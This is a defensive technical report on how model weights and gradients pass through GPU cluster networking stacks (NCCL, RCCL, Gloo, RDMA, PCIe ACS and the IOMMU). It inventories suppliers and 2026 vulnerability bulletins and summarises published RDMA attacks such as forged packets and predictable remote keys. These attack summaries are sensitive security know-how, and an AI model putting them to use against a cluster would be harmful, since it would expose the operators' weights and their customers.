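NVIDIA's SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) lets network switches perform part of a collective operation. In an all-reduce, the switch adds the ranks' gradients and forwards only the sum, which reduces traffic.

The switch has to read the numbers to add them. If the GPUs encrypted their gradients with an ordinary cipher, the sum of the ciphertexts would be meaningless. An operator who wants encryption from GPU to GPU therefore has to either give up these reductions or trust the switches with the keys. This tradeoff matters most for runs that start from a public model, because their gradients can be as sensitive as the weights.

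SHARP on InfiniBand is off by default. NVIDIA's *NCCL-RDMA-SHARP Plugins* explains how to enable it with a plugin and the setting `NCCL_COLLNET_ENABLE=1`. The plugin also replaces NCCL's built-in transport between nodes, so it belongs in the inventory even if a job never uses a switch to sum data.

NVLink SHARP does the same work in the NVLink switches that join GPUs. NCCL enables it by default on Hopper and later GPUs with a compatible switch, so a switch chip may process gradients even if no one requested it.

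In version 2.19.1, the InfiniBand form supported only all-reduce. NVIDIA's *User Buffer Registration* now also lists reduce-scatter and all-gather as supported operations, so weights can pass through this mechanism too. An all-gather involves no addition, so in principle a switch could copy encrypted pieces without decrypting them.

### Registering the model's own memory

Staging adds copies that, in Si and colleagues' measurements, could double the transfer time between two servers for small messages. NCCL therefore offers user buffer registration, in which the program registers its own arrays and the NIC reads and writes them directly. This removes two of the plaintext copies in the table above. NVIDIA introduced it for collectives across several nodes in NCCL 2.24.

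In exchange, direct registration gives the NIC access to much more memory than staging does. The rkey held by a remote machine may give access to a whole shard or gathered layer, rather than a few megabytes containing the most recently transferred data. That access lasts until the program removes the registration.

Calling the registration function does not guarantee that NCCL uses this route. PXN, which is on by default where the platform supports it, is incompatible with direct registration for the network. While PXN is on, NCCL keeps using its staging buffers even after a program has registered its own. An administrator must set `NCCL_PXN_DISABLE=1` to change this. NCCL may also fall back to an internal buffer if the memory came from an unsuitable allocator.

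Meta avoids staging more consistently. In one mode, its NCCLX library, which it used for the Llama 4 models, tracks the GPU memory PyTorch allocates and registers each array when a collective first uses it. In another, the library registers a large pool in advance for all arrays that will cross the network. To avoid waste, Meta also lets ordinary arrays use free space in that pool when GPU memory is nearly full, so data that no one meant to send can end up in memory that the NIC is permitted to access.

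### GPUs that drive the network card

In recent NCCL releases, a GPU program can start a network transfer itself. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this feature, known as GIN. In the first, the GPU writes requests directly to the NIC, without a proxy thread. In the second, the GPU queues a 64-byte description of each transfer, and a CPU thread passes it to the NIC. The second version works with any RDMA-capable NIC.

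The set-up still runs on the CPU, and the kernel still has to give the NIC access to GPU memory. All ranks register a "window" of memory together, and each receives handles with the remote keys for every other rank's window, so a transfer needs no clear-to-send message. *NCCL EP* (2026), which describes a library built on GIN, lists one operation for reading remote GPU memory and another for writing it.

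In the older scheme, the receiver uses each clear-to-send message to specify where the sender may write next. With GIN, every rank has keys to all the windows from the start and can use them at any time, without any action by the other side. If a window contains weights, a single compromised rank may be able to read them from every peer. A monitor that watches only the proxy thread would miss transfers in which the GPU drives the NIC directly.

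GIN so far mainly sends tokens between experts in mixture-of-experts models, which puts activations on the network. NVIDIA lists NCCL's own GIN-based collectives as off by default because they can't yet respond to an abort command, so a standard all-gather of weights still relies on the CPU. However, any program can use GIN for its own transfers, and more hardware now supports it. Hamidouche and colleagues give ConnectX-6 Dx as the oldest NVIDIA adapter that the GPU can control directly, while NVIDIA's *Device-Initiated Communication* lists ConnectX-4 as supported. Release 2.31.2 also added direct control for Amazon's EFA network.

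The same interface has a mode for GPUs that can reach each other over NVLink or PCIe. NCCL maps the other GPUs' windows into the local address space, and a program reads them with ordinary load instructions, so the reads don't go through a library call that an operator could log.

Another recent option instead frees the GPU's processors from communication. According to NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.7*, an all-gather can now use a CPU proxy between nodes and the GPUs' dedicated copy hardware within each node. Programs have to request this mode and register their buffers in a window.

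### RCCL on AMD hardware

RCCL descends from NCCL. Its source files, such as AMD's *utils.cpp*, carry NVIDIA's copyright notice with AMD's modifications listed below it, and many settings keep the prefix `NCCL_`. RCCL also moves data between nodes in broadly the same way, using staging buffers, a proxy thread and an RDMA or socket transport.

Within an AMD node, xGMI takes the place of NVLink, and AMD's GPU driver does the work of nvidia-peermem. AMD has no counterpart to NVLink SHARP, which its *RCCL environment variables* marks as not valid for RCCL, so no switch adds gradients on the links between AMD GPUs. According to the same documentation, RCCL leaves CUDA-style virtual memory management off by default. NCCL requires that feature for the shared windows that GIN uses.

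RCCL also loads network plugins written for NCCL's interface from `librccl-net.so`, according to AMD's *Using the NCCL Net plugin API*. A plugin replaces the code that communicates with the NIC, so two clusters with the same RCCL version may send weights through different software.

On LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with AMD GPUs, RCCL tries to use the management network by default unless the user names the high-speed interfaces, according to a user guide also titled *RCCL environment variables*. If a job there fell back to sockets as well, its weights could cross a network that nobody had planned to secure for model weights.

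RCCL's version numbers follow NCCL's. AMD's 2026 manual covers release 2.27.7, while GIN first appeared in NCCL 2.28. The newest NCCL documentation may therefore describe features that a given RCCL build lacks, so any comparison of the two libraries should be based on the installed releases.

### Gloo and the route through the CPU

Gloo normally works on data in host memory. When a PyTorch program uses Gloo to send an array from a GPU, PyTorch copies the array into pinned host memory, Gloo exchanges the data with the other ranks (usually over TCP), and PyTorch copies the result back to the GPU. This leaves plaintext in each node's pinned buffer and, briefly, in the kernel's network buffers.

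Weights can end up on this route even though few operators would choose it for a large model. For example, PyTorch can set up both Gloo and NCCL. If a program then loads a model into main memory on rank 0 and broadcasts it before moving it to the GPUs, Gloo carries every weight, even if all later traffic uses NCCL. If the program moves the model to the GPU before the broadcast, NCCL carries the weights instead.

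### Confirming the path from the logs

NCCL can record which transport it selects for each connection. The following settings write a separate file for each process, with the machine's name and the process number in the filename:

```
NCCL_DEBUG=INFO
NCCL_DEBUG_SUBSYS=INIT,ENV,NET,P2P,SHM,REG,TUNING
NCCL_DEBUG_FILE=/tmp/nccl.%h.%p
```

The test should run at least one real operation of each kind that the job uses, because recent versions don't connect the ranks until they need to. Most connection lines name two ranks and end with "via" and a path:

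| Text after "via" | Path | Plaintext in host memory? |
|---|---|---|
| `P2P/IPC` or `P2P/CUMEM` | Direct GPU access over NVLink or PCIe, between processes | No |
| `P2P/direct pointer` | Direct GPU access within one process | No |
| `SHM` | Shared host memory inside a node | Yes |
| `NET/IB/0/GDRDMA` | RDMA directly to or from GPU memory | Only for LL messages |
| `NET/IB/0` | RDMA with staging in host memory | Yes |
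| `NET/Socket/0` | TCP/IP | Yes, including the kernel's buffers |

The digit is the network device number. A second number in brackets after it means that another rank's GPU relays the data through PXN. If a plugin is used, its name replaces `IB`. Google Cloud's gIB plugin, for example, logs a line beginning `NET/gIB` at start-up.

Send and receive connections have separate lines, and both are worth reading because a server without NVLink may show `GDRDMA` for receiving only. The label describes the whole connection, so it doesn't show whether a particular message used LL. The TUNING entries show which protocol was chosen. If they list LL for operations that carry weights, `NCCL_PROTO=^LL` excludes it, although NVIDIA discourages changing this setting except to work around a suspected bug. Since version 2.24, the setting can apply to a single collective, which limits the effect on performance.

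One misconfigured node can use a different path from the rest. Settings may come from a file such as `/etc/nccl.conf` as well as from the job, so checking the launch script is not enough. NCCL 2.31.2 can compare settings across ranks when a user sets `NCCL_RUN_RAS_DIAGNOSTICS=1`.

These logs are good evidence of a configuration mistake, but they are unreliable if an intruder controls the host, because the intruder can change the library that writes them. Switch counters offer a partial check from outside the host. They can show that a node sent the expected volume of data over the RDMA network, but not whether the data passed through host memory first.

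## Counting the code and the vendors

The library that starts a transfer is one of many components that can expose the weights. Any code in the same process as the model can read them, as can the operating system kernel and the firmware on the GPU and the NIC. Because the data is unencrypted, every switch on the network path can read it too.

Amazon's network plugin for NCCL, aws-ofi-nccl, passes NCCL's requests to libfabric, an open-source library that gives programs one interface to several kinds of network. UCX is a similar library. Below both is rdma-core, the standard set of RDMA libraries for Linux programs, which puts requests into the NIC's queues. On an InfiniBand network, a subnet manager assigns addresses and fills in the switches' forwarding tables. NVIDIA sells one as part of its Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). Slurm is a scheduler that decides which nodes run which job.

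In the table below, "read" means an attacker who controls the component could obtain plaintext weights, even if the component never handles them in normal use. "Redirect" means the attacker could change where the weights go.

| Component | Maintainer | Source | Privilege | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's distributed layer | PyTorch project | Open | User process | Count from source | Read, redirect |
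| NCCL | NVIDIA | Open | User process and GPU | Count from source | Read, redirect |
| RCCL | AMD | Open | User process and GPU | Count from source | Read, redirect |
| Gloo | PyTorch project | Open | User process | Count from source | Read, redirect |
| aws-ofi-nccl | Amazon | Open | User process | Count from source | Read, redirect |
| UCX, libfabric | Their own open-source projects | Open | User process | Count from source | Read, redirect |
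| rdma-core | Linux RDMA developers | Open | User process | Count from source | Read, redirect |
| Linux kernel, with its RDMA subsystem and NIC drivers | Kernel developers and NIC makers | Open | Kernel | Over 43 million lines in all | Read, redirect |
| nvidia-peermem | NVIDIA | Open | Kernel | Count from source | Read, redirect |
| NVIDIA GPU kernel driver | NVIDIA | Open or closed version | Kernel | Core of 6.3 MB (open) or 44 MB (closed), compiled | Read, redirect |
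| AMD GPU kernel driver | AMD | Open | Kernel | About 6.35 million lines | Read, redirect |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA or AMD | Closed | Device | Lines not public | Read, redirect |
| NIC firmware | NIC maker | Closed | Device | Not public | Read, redirect |
| Switch operating system and firmware | Switch maker | Mostly closed | Device | Not public | Read, redirect |
| Subnet manager (UFM) | NVIDIA | Closed | Network-wide control | Not public | Redirect |
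| Slurm | NVIDIA | Open | Root on each node | Count from source | Read, redirect |

No row has the role "only forwards". A switch normally only forwards packets, but whoever controls it can configure it to copy them to another port. While the weights are in plaintext, only passive parts, such as copper cables, have that role. Encrypting traffic between nodes would change the switches' role.

The first seven rows also understate the problem. Libraries such as libfabric mostly handle addresses and lengths, but they share the process's memory with the model, as does every other package the job imports, including ones for logging or plotting.

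### What the published sizes measure

The largest line counts come from Michael Larabel of the Linux news site Phoronix. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) reports the total he got in July 2026 with the counting program cloc. OSTechNix puts AMD's GPU driver, the largest driver in the kernel, at about 6.35 million lines.

*Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* breaks down an earlier count, from February 2026, for Linux 7.0-rc1. AMD's driver then had 5.2 million lines of code, 631,000 lines of comments and 214,000 blank lines, in a kernel of 39.2 million lines. Most of the driver's growth since 2023 came from automatically generated header files for individual GPU models. These files mainly name hardware registers and contain little logic that could go wrong. The driver is about 15% of the kernel by line count, but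 probably has a much smaller share of the places where a flaw could occur.

The available figures for NVIDIA's driver are compiled sizes. threedots.ovh lists 44 MB for the core of the proprietary kernel driver and 6.3 MB for the core of the open one. These sizes aren't directly comparable, because the proprietary file includes some firmware and the open driver leaves many tasks to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU itself. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes a driver split between the host's CPU and the GSP. The 62 MB in the title is the size of the firmware files that NVIDIA contributed to Linux's shared collection. AMD's folder in that collection holds 80 MB.

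According to NVIDIA's driver notes, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open kernel modules. Confidential computing and DMA-BUF also require them. Anyone can inspect these modules, but the GSP firmware, the part of the driver that runs on the GPU, remains closed. NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* states that GPUs that support this firmware use it by default.

For the rows marked "count from source", a count of the installed version is more useful than a published total and takes minutes:

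```
cloc nccl/src
cloc linux/drivers/infiniband linux/drivers/net/ethernet/mellanox/mlx5
```

The second command covers the kernel's RDMA subsystem, every vendor's RDMA driver and the rest of NVIDIA's NIC driver. The two kernel totals above are five months apart and differ by almost 10%, and part of that difference may come from the counting method. An inventory should therefore record the version, the date and whether the total includes comments and blank lines.

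### Code on the disk and code in use

A node runs only a small part of what its suppliers ship. Linux includes drivers for thousands of devices, but a server loads only those for its own hardware. NVIDIA's build process for NCCL compiles GPU code for every supported generation unless the user picks one, so most of the resulting file never runs on a given GPU.

A count can also easily miss code that does run. PyTorch packages often include their own copy of NCCL, so the copy in the system directories may not be the one in use. Many operators replace the kernel's RDMA drivers with those in NVIDIA's DOCA-Host package, so counting the standard kernel source would measure the wrong drivers for those systems.

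Some applications bypass the usual library. *MSCCL++* (Shah, Jangda and colleagues, 2025) describes custom communication code as common in the most demanding AI applications. Its example is NVIDIA's inference software TensorRT-LLM, which uses its own all-reduce for small messages and NCCL for larger ones. The MSCCL++ library, from Microsoft, offers the same interface as NCCL, so an operator can substitute it without changing the application. A search of the application's source for NCCL calls would not reveal the switch.

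On a running node, these commands show most of what is in use:

```
grep -E 'nccl|rccl|fabric|ucp|ibverbs' /proc/PID/maps
lsmod
ibv_devinfo
nvidia-smi -q
```

The first command lists the communication libraries in process PID. The others show the kernel modules and the versions of the NIC's firmware, NVIDIA's driver and NVIDIA's GSP firmware. A library built into another one, as Gloo normally is in PyTorch's packages, will not appear under its own name.

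Code size matters most where an attacker can supply the input, so a thousand lines of NIC firmware that parse requests from other tenants deserve more attention than a million lines of register names.

### Suppliers in three clusters

In the comparison below, a supplier is an organisation that can release a new version of a component in the table, or of the server that contains it. The Linux kernel and rdma-core developers count as one supplier. The count excludes CPU makers, cable makers and the company that packages Linux because they would add about the same number to each total. Dell, Broadcom and Arista represent any maker of servers, NICs and switches, respectively.

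| Part | NVIDIA GPUs on InfiniBand | AMD GPUs on Ethernet | NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon's EFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, driver and firmware | NVIDIA | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Communication library | NVIDIA | AMD | NVIDIA |
| NIC and firmware | NVIDIA | Broadcom | Amazon |
| Network plugin | None | None | Amazon and the libfabric project |
| Switches and routing | NVIDIA | Arista, with Broadcom chips | Amazon |
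| Server | Dell | Dell | Amazon |
| Framework | PyTorch project | PyTorch project | PyTorch project |
| Kernel and rdma-core | Linux community | Linux community | Linux community |
| Suppliers | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The AMD cluster depends on more companies than the six that can update it. *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020) found that RCCL descended from NCCL and had the same core algorithms. RCCL has also adopted MSCCL++, according to Shah and colleagues. AMD therefore ships code that NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote. A flaw in the code that RCCL shares with NCCL could affect both, and AMD's users would have to wait for AMD to port the fix.

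In the third cluster, Amazon supplies, operates and rents out the equipment. A customer can't inspect the switches or decide when to update the NIC's firmware, but Amazon can update both without waiting for a server maker.

Each additional supplier increases the risk, because any one of them could expose plaintext weights. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the yearly chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n suppliers, or 7.8% for four, 9.6% for five and 11.4% for six.

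This calculation is weak because it assumes that suppliers are equally risky. In the InfiniBand cluster, NVIDIA provides the GPU, the library, the NIC, the switches and the subnet manager, and each product has its own ways to fail. Splitting NVIDIA into four companies, each with a quarter of its risk, would raise the supplier count to seven but leave the total risk about the same.

Dependence on one company brings a risk that the formula omits. A thief who got into NVIDIA's build systems might be able to alter several layers at once. Switch counters could reveal a host that misreports its traffic, but this check would be weaker because the counters and the host's NIC would come from the same company.

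Using fewer suppliers is better for plaintext weights, provided that they are monitored independently. A monitoring system from another company can receive connection records and byte counts without seeing any packets. But a second brand of switch adds another party that can read the weights, and it works as a check only if someone compares its records with those of the first.

### What NVIDIA's bulletins report

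A second way to compare components is by their published security flaws. Each flaw normally has a CVE number, which identifies it, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10.

The most worrying entries for shared clusters date from July 2026. A NIC can present itself as several virtual functions, and the host can assign each one to a different customer's virtual machine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes a flaw in ConnectX and BlueField that lets a user with access to a virtual function write outside the intended memory and possibly run code on the device. BlueField cards are NICs with their own processors and operating system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same terms, and both score 9.0. An attacker who ran code on the card could bypass its checks on rkeys and protection domains.

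Another flaw with a score of 9.0 followed later that month. It affects the part of BlueField-3 that presents virtual network devices to virtual machines. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* explains that an attacker could write arbitrary data to unintended places in memory. The ConnectX flaw in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) scores only 6.7 because the attacker must already have high privileges.

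Switches have had similar problems. NVIDIA's two switch operating systems are Cumulus Linux, for Ethernet, and NVOS, for InfiniBand and NVLink. In February 2026 NVIDIA fixed flaws in the configuration interface that both use. One of the flaws let a low-privileged user inject commands, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026).

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) summarises three more from August. One is an overflow in how Cumulus Linux handles LLDP, a protocol that neighbouring devices use to announce themselves. It can let an attacker run code on the switch. Servers usually connect directly to a switch, so a compromised server may be able to send the malicious message.

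A week later NVIDIA disclosed flaws in UFM. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) rates one of them 8.8, a flaw in the web interface that could let an attacker run code. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* covers a cryptographic key that NVIDIA had built into the product, which an attacker would need local access to the UFM machine to exploit. An attacker who controlled UFM could also control the routes that weights take across an InfiniBand network.

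The first versions without the main flaws are as follows:

| Product | Published | First fixed version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX and BlueField, command interface | 1 July 2026 | 46.3008; older long-term branches 35.8002, 39.8002 and 43.8002 | Lutra Security |
| Cumulus Linux | 18 August 2026 | 5.16; long-term branches 5.11.5 and 5.9.5 | AhnLab |
| NVOS | 18 August 2026 | 25.0.2.4438 for GB300; 25.0.2.6077 for XDR InfiniBand switches | AhnLab |

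Vendors can disclose a flaw long after they fix it. NVIDIA's list of long-term firmware releases gives version 22.47.1026 for the ConnectX-6 Dx in October 2025. The first number seems to identify the NIC model, and the rest, 47.1026, is later than 46.3008. If so, firmware without the two command-interface flaws was available at least eight months before NVIDIA disclosed them. AMD (2026) disclosed GPU flaws in May 2026 that it had fixed in a driver released in September 2025. Operators who routinely install updates get some fixes before attackers can read about the flaws.

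Those who wait for their server maker to release a fix can patch late. NVIDIA publicly disclosed a flaw in DOCA-Host in July 2025, and Dell's *DSA-2026-108* announced a remedy for PowerEdge servers in 2026, at least five months later.

The communication libraries barely appear in these records. stack.watch doesn't list NCCL among NVIDIA's products, but it omits UFM too, so the absence is weak evidence. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes one flaw in a function with NCCL in its name, but the faulty code is in PyTorch and causes a local crash. CVE-2025-47277 is also outside NCCL, in the code that the inference engine vLLM uses to set up NCCL connections.

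AMD's 2026 bulletins concern parts of the system other than RCCL. *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* (AMD, 2026) covers most of AMD's data-centre GPUs. *AMD GPU Firmware Improper Cleanup of Shared Register Resources* (stack.watch, 2026) describes firmware that could let an administrator of one virtual machine reach another virtual machine's GPU registers.

Software outside the network path may offer attackers an easier way in. stack.watch lists a Slurm flaw from November 2026 that lets a user alter a job's list of nodes and gain access to nodes outside the job. It also lists several flaws in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, that let a malicious checkpoint file run code. That code would run in the process that holds the weights, so an attacker would not have to attack the network.

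### Why a short list of flaws is weak evidence

The number of published flaws depends on how many exist and what share of them people find and report. Suppose two components have 200 flaws each. If researchers find and report 25% of the flaws in the first and 2% in the second, the public record will show 50 flaws and 4, and the second component will look more than ten times safer.

NVIDIA's networking products probably resemble the second. Few outsiders appear to be looking for flaws in them. NVIDIA's page crediting people who report flaws names well over a hundred outside researchers and teams, but of eighteen networking flaws published between July 2025 and August 2026, it credits an outsider, a researcher at ByteDance, with only one. NVIDIA's own staff may have found most of the others, which would be a good sign, and some finders may not have wanted credit.

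Cost is one likely reason. Anyone with a gaming PC can test NVIDIA's GPU driver, whereas testing an InfiniBand network takes a switch and several NICs. The firmware is also closed and hard to analyse. Outsiders with the equipment do find flaws. In 2023 NVIDIA credited Xinhao Kong and eight colleagues with finding three in ConnectX NICs.

Open source code doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Hu and colleagues call NCCL's internal design "largely opaque" even though its code and interface documentation are public. NCCL is also designed for jobs whose ranks cooperate, so its developers could reasonably treat a crash after a malformed message from another rank as an ordinary bug. In that case it would never get a CVE number. An operator worried about a compromised node in the job might consider the same bug a security flaw.

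The absence of published flaws in NCCL and RCCL is therefore best recorded as "unknown". Better evidence would be an outside audit, regular automated testing with malformed input, or a list of credited researchers independent of the vendor.

### AI-found flaws in code of this size

By late November 2026, stack.watch had counted 418 NVIDIA flaws for the year, up from 174 in all of 2025 and more than the 412 it counted for 2018 through 2025 combined. Its earlier totals are somewhat low, since it counts 28 flaws for 2023 and NVIDIA's credits page includes at least 36 with 2023 numbers, but the rise is far too large for that to explain. The average severity also rose, from 6.74 to 7.33.

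These totals don't show how many of the flaws AI found, but AI tools are now among the finders. NVIDIA credits the discovery of one flaw to a team at the Chinese company Tencent and its Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine, and thanks an AI agent from the security company Wiz. AI also checks new code before it reaches users. In April 2026, a review bot based on Anthropic's Claude commented on a fix for AMD's GPU driver proposed in *drm/amdgpu* (van de Ven, 2026).

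The ability to search easily for flaws matters more as code grows, because a group of AI agents can closely read millions of lines, which is too many for a person. AMD's driver has 5.2 million lines, so it would contain 52 exploitable flaws if we assume one per 100,000 lines. The true rate is unknown, and the driver's generated headers should lower it. But an attacker needs only one flaw reachable from where they start, while the operator has to install every relevant fix.

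Closed firmware offers less protection than it used to, since AI tools can analyse compiled programs in addition to source code. Anyone can download NVIDIA's GSP firmware from Linux's firmware collection. A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

Installing updates is likely to be the limiting step for defenders. New NIC firmware usually takes effect only after a reset, which interrupts any training job on that node. If a cluster of 1,000 nodes updates 50 at a time and each batch takes half an hour, the whole update takes ten hours. An operator who updates only twice a year will spend months exposed to published flaws. An increase in published flaws poses much less risk to an operator who can update within days of a security bulletin and has removed the drivers, plugins and switch services that no job needs.

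## Checking who can read GPU memory when the kernel is bypassed

A fully updated cluster can still let the wrong machine read a GPU's memory, because the kernel does not check individual RDMA transfers. The NIC compares each request with a few numbers from setup, and the IOMMU may limit which memory the NIC can reach. If the operator configures these checks well, they can keep out other customers and unrelated machines, but they cannot keep weights from a node that the job itself sends them to.

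### What the kernel still controls

During set-up, the kernel checks that any memory a program registers belongs to that program. Pinkerton and Deleganes assign this check to a trusted resource manager, which must prevent anyone from creating a key to memory they aren't authorized to expose. For GPU memory, the GPU's kernel driver is also involved in the check, because it tracks which process owns which memory.

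According to *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the Linux kernel records which process owns a new queue pair but otherwise passes the command to create it to the NIC almost unexamined. The standard kernel has no hook that lets an administrator approve or refuse each new queue pair or memory region. Its RDMA security hooks cover other matters, such as InfiniBand partition keys. The application therefore decides which memory to expose, and an administrator can't set a rule in Linux that lets a job expose its staging buffers but not the model weights.

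Three cruder controls are available:

- Programs reach the NIC's RDMA functions through device files such as `/dev/infiniband/uverbs0`. Linux lets any local user open these by default, so an operator can withdraw access from monitoring agents and other software that has no use for RDMA.
- The limit on locked memory restricts how much main memory a program can pin. It normally leaves GPU memory out.
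- The RDMA controller, part of the kernel's control groups, caps how many objects a group of processes can create on a NIC. One counter covers queue pairs, memory regions and everything else, and it ignores size, so a single permitted region could span a whole GPU. Wang and colleagues mention a proposal to count registered bytes, which is still under review.

Once the connection is ready, the kernel's usual functions either move elsewhere or stop:

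| Function | Ordinary TCP connection | RDMA transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Kernel, at each system call | NIC, using tables from the set-up stage |
| Filtering | Kernel firewall, for each packet | Switch or NIC, if it has the feature |
| Logging | Kernel and server software | Normally nothing on the machine whose memory is read |

Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, add that encryption in the kernel can't see this traffic either.

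Refused requests are also easy to miss. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the NIC drops an invalid request without notifying the application it was aimed at. NVIDIA's NICs do count these refusals in a Linux counter called `resp_remote_access_errors`. The count should stay at or near zero in a healthy job, so a sudden rise on one node is worth an alert.

### What the NIC and the IOMMU check

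A remote read has to pass four checks before any data leaves the GPU:

| Check | Who sets it | What it covers | How to revoke it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue pair | The program, through the kernel; the NIC picks the number | One connection, with its own read and write permissions | Destroy it or end the process | Packets don't identify the queue pair that sent them |
| Protection domain | The program | All queue pairs and regions that the program puts in it | Remove those queue pairs and regions | Many programs use one domain for everything |
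| Remote key | The NIC and its driver, at registration | One memory region, which may be a small buffer or most of a GPU | Deregister the region | Often predictable, and visible to anyone who captures a request |
| IOMMU | The kernel or hypervisor | All the memory that one device may reach | Remove the mapping | Often off, or bypassed between a GPU and a NIC |

Each packet carries the number of its destination queue pair but not of its source queue pair. The receiving NIC also compares the sender's network address with the one it has stored, which distinguishes between machines but not between programs on the same machine.

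Revoking a queue pair by killing its process is slower than it looks, because the kernel reclaims the process's queue pairs and memory regions in the background. Wang and colleagues point out that other software can't see when this happens. During an incident, disabling the switch port cuts a node off faster.

Protection domains separate a program's connections from one another only if the program creates more than one. Xing and colleagues report that many open-source RDMA projects use a single domain, and that none of the 13 public RDMA systems they examined used memory windows, an RDMA feature that gives one queue pair access to a narrower range of memory. NCCL allocates one domain for each NIC in each process and uses it for all connections through that NIC. This is reasonable while every peer belongs to the same job. On a storage server with several customers, however, if all connections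 shared a domain, only the rkey would protect one customer's data from another.

A random 32-bit rkey would be hard to guess, since there are about 4.3 billion possible values. But researchers have found that NICs often choose rkeys in predictable ways, as described below. The address is also easy to guess, because the usual randomisation of memory addresses doesn't apply to memory exposed over RDMA. Someone who can capture traffic doesn't need to guess, since each read or write request contains both the address and the rkey in plaintext.

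An RDMA send needs no rkey. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how the data goes into a buffer that the receiver's CPU has already provided. The sender therefore cannot choose the address. The drawback is that the receiver's CPU has to take part.

A valid key can also expose more than its owner intended. Pinkerton and Deleganes list attacks that include reading stale data, reading a buffer after the transfer has finished, and using a valid key to reach data the owner didn't mean to share. When traffic stops, NCCL's staging buffers still hold the last chunks they received, so a valid key could expose stale data there.

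The rkey check can contain bugs. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-46114* describes one in Linux's software RDMA driver, which lets machines with ordinary network cards use RDMA without specialized hardware. The driver didn't check the length of one kind of request, so a remote machine could receive fragments of kernel memory. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. GPU clusters mostly use NICs that do the rkey check in hardware and firmware, so this flaw wouldn't affect them directly.

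Unlike the other three checks, the IOMMU checks which local device is requesting memory. It can't identify the remote machine that prompted the request. If an attacker presents a stolen rkey, the victim's own NIC makes a normal request for memory it is allowed to reach, so the IOMMU lets it through. The IOMMU can still contain a NIC that is faulty or under an attacker's control. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* warns that weak IOMMU enforcement can let a device reach memory outside the area assigned to its tenant.

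### PCIe access control and GPU-to-NIC speed

GPUDirect RDMA is fastest when the GPU and the NIC share a PCIe switch, because data can move between them without passing through the CPU. This path also bypasses the IOMMU, which sits on the CPU side. If redirection is turned on in PCIe Access Control Services (ACS), the switch sends each device's requests up to the CPU side for the IOMMU to check, even if the destination is on the same switch.

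Redirecting traffic through the CPU can greatly reduce bandwidth. Suppose one GPU and one 400 Gb/s NIC share a switch, whose 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the CPU carries about 63 GB/s in each direction. At full speed, the NIC sends 50 GB/s and receives 50 GB/s. With redirection, both streams travel up the link and back down, which requires 100 GB/s in each direction. Throughput would fall by at least 37%, even with no other traffic on the link.

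NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for NCCL favours speed. It warns that IO virtualisation can redirect GPU traffic through the CPU, causing a large slowdown or a hang, and advises disabling ACS on PCIe switches. On some servers, this requires turning off the IOMMU in the BIOS. NVIDIA's guide to GPUDirect RDMA has also traditionally required the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode, in which it leaves addresses unchanged and so doesn't restrict which memory a device can access.

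Virtual machines are the exception, because they need ACS to keep one customer's devices from accessing another's memory. NVIDIA recommends enabling Address Translation Services (ATS) on the NIC there. The NIC gets an address from the IOMMU in advance, and the switch then lets it use that address directly. This recovers most of the speed, but the switch doesn't check that the address came from the IOMMU, so a malicious NIC could make one up.

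These commands show how a Linux server is set up:

```
sudo lspci -vvv | grep ACSCtl
cat /sys/kernel/iommu_groups/*/type
```

In the first output, `SrcValid+` suggests that ACS is on for that device, and `ReqRedir+` means it redirects requests. In the second, `identity` means pass-through mode.

Turning off redirection between a GPU and its NIC is defensible if one customer has the whole server. A compromised NIC could then read the GPU's memory, which matters most when an attacker has physical access or controls the NIC's firmware. Linux's `pci=disable_acs_redir=` option turns off redirection only for the devices an administrator names, so storage devices and spare slots can keep their protection. The kernel's documentation warns that the option removes the isolation between the named devices.

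On a server that several customers share, ACS and the IOMMU should stay on, with ATS if the hardware supports it.

### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

Most of the evidence on how these checks fail comes from three papers. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on the NICs' security mechanisms. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) extends that work to attackers without administrator rights and to storage systems that use RDMA. Xing and colleagues designed a defence that runs in network switches, and Taranov and colleagues cite it as one way to stop the packets they forged.

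| Work | Attacker | Hardware | Result | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenberger and colleagues | Users and administrators of other machines, a malicious network, or malware on a client | Mellanox and Broadcom NICs; forged packets on RoCE only | Forged packets, unauthorised memory access and denial of service | Several measures for existing networks, including less predictable identifiers |
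| Taranov and colleagues | An ordinary user who shares the victim's NIC, or an administrator of another machine | 31 Mellanox and Broadcom NICs of five models for predictable numbers; forged packets on both RoCE and InfiniBand | Forged packets in any connection on the shared NIC, including the kernel's own | Sender's queue pair number in each packet, short-lived registrations and a secure transport |
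| Xing and colleagues | Malicious clients on a trusted network | RoCEv2 networks with programmable switches | A design that blocks or records the attacks above | Checks on addresses, memory ranges and request patterns in the switch |

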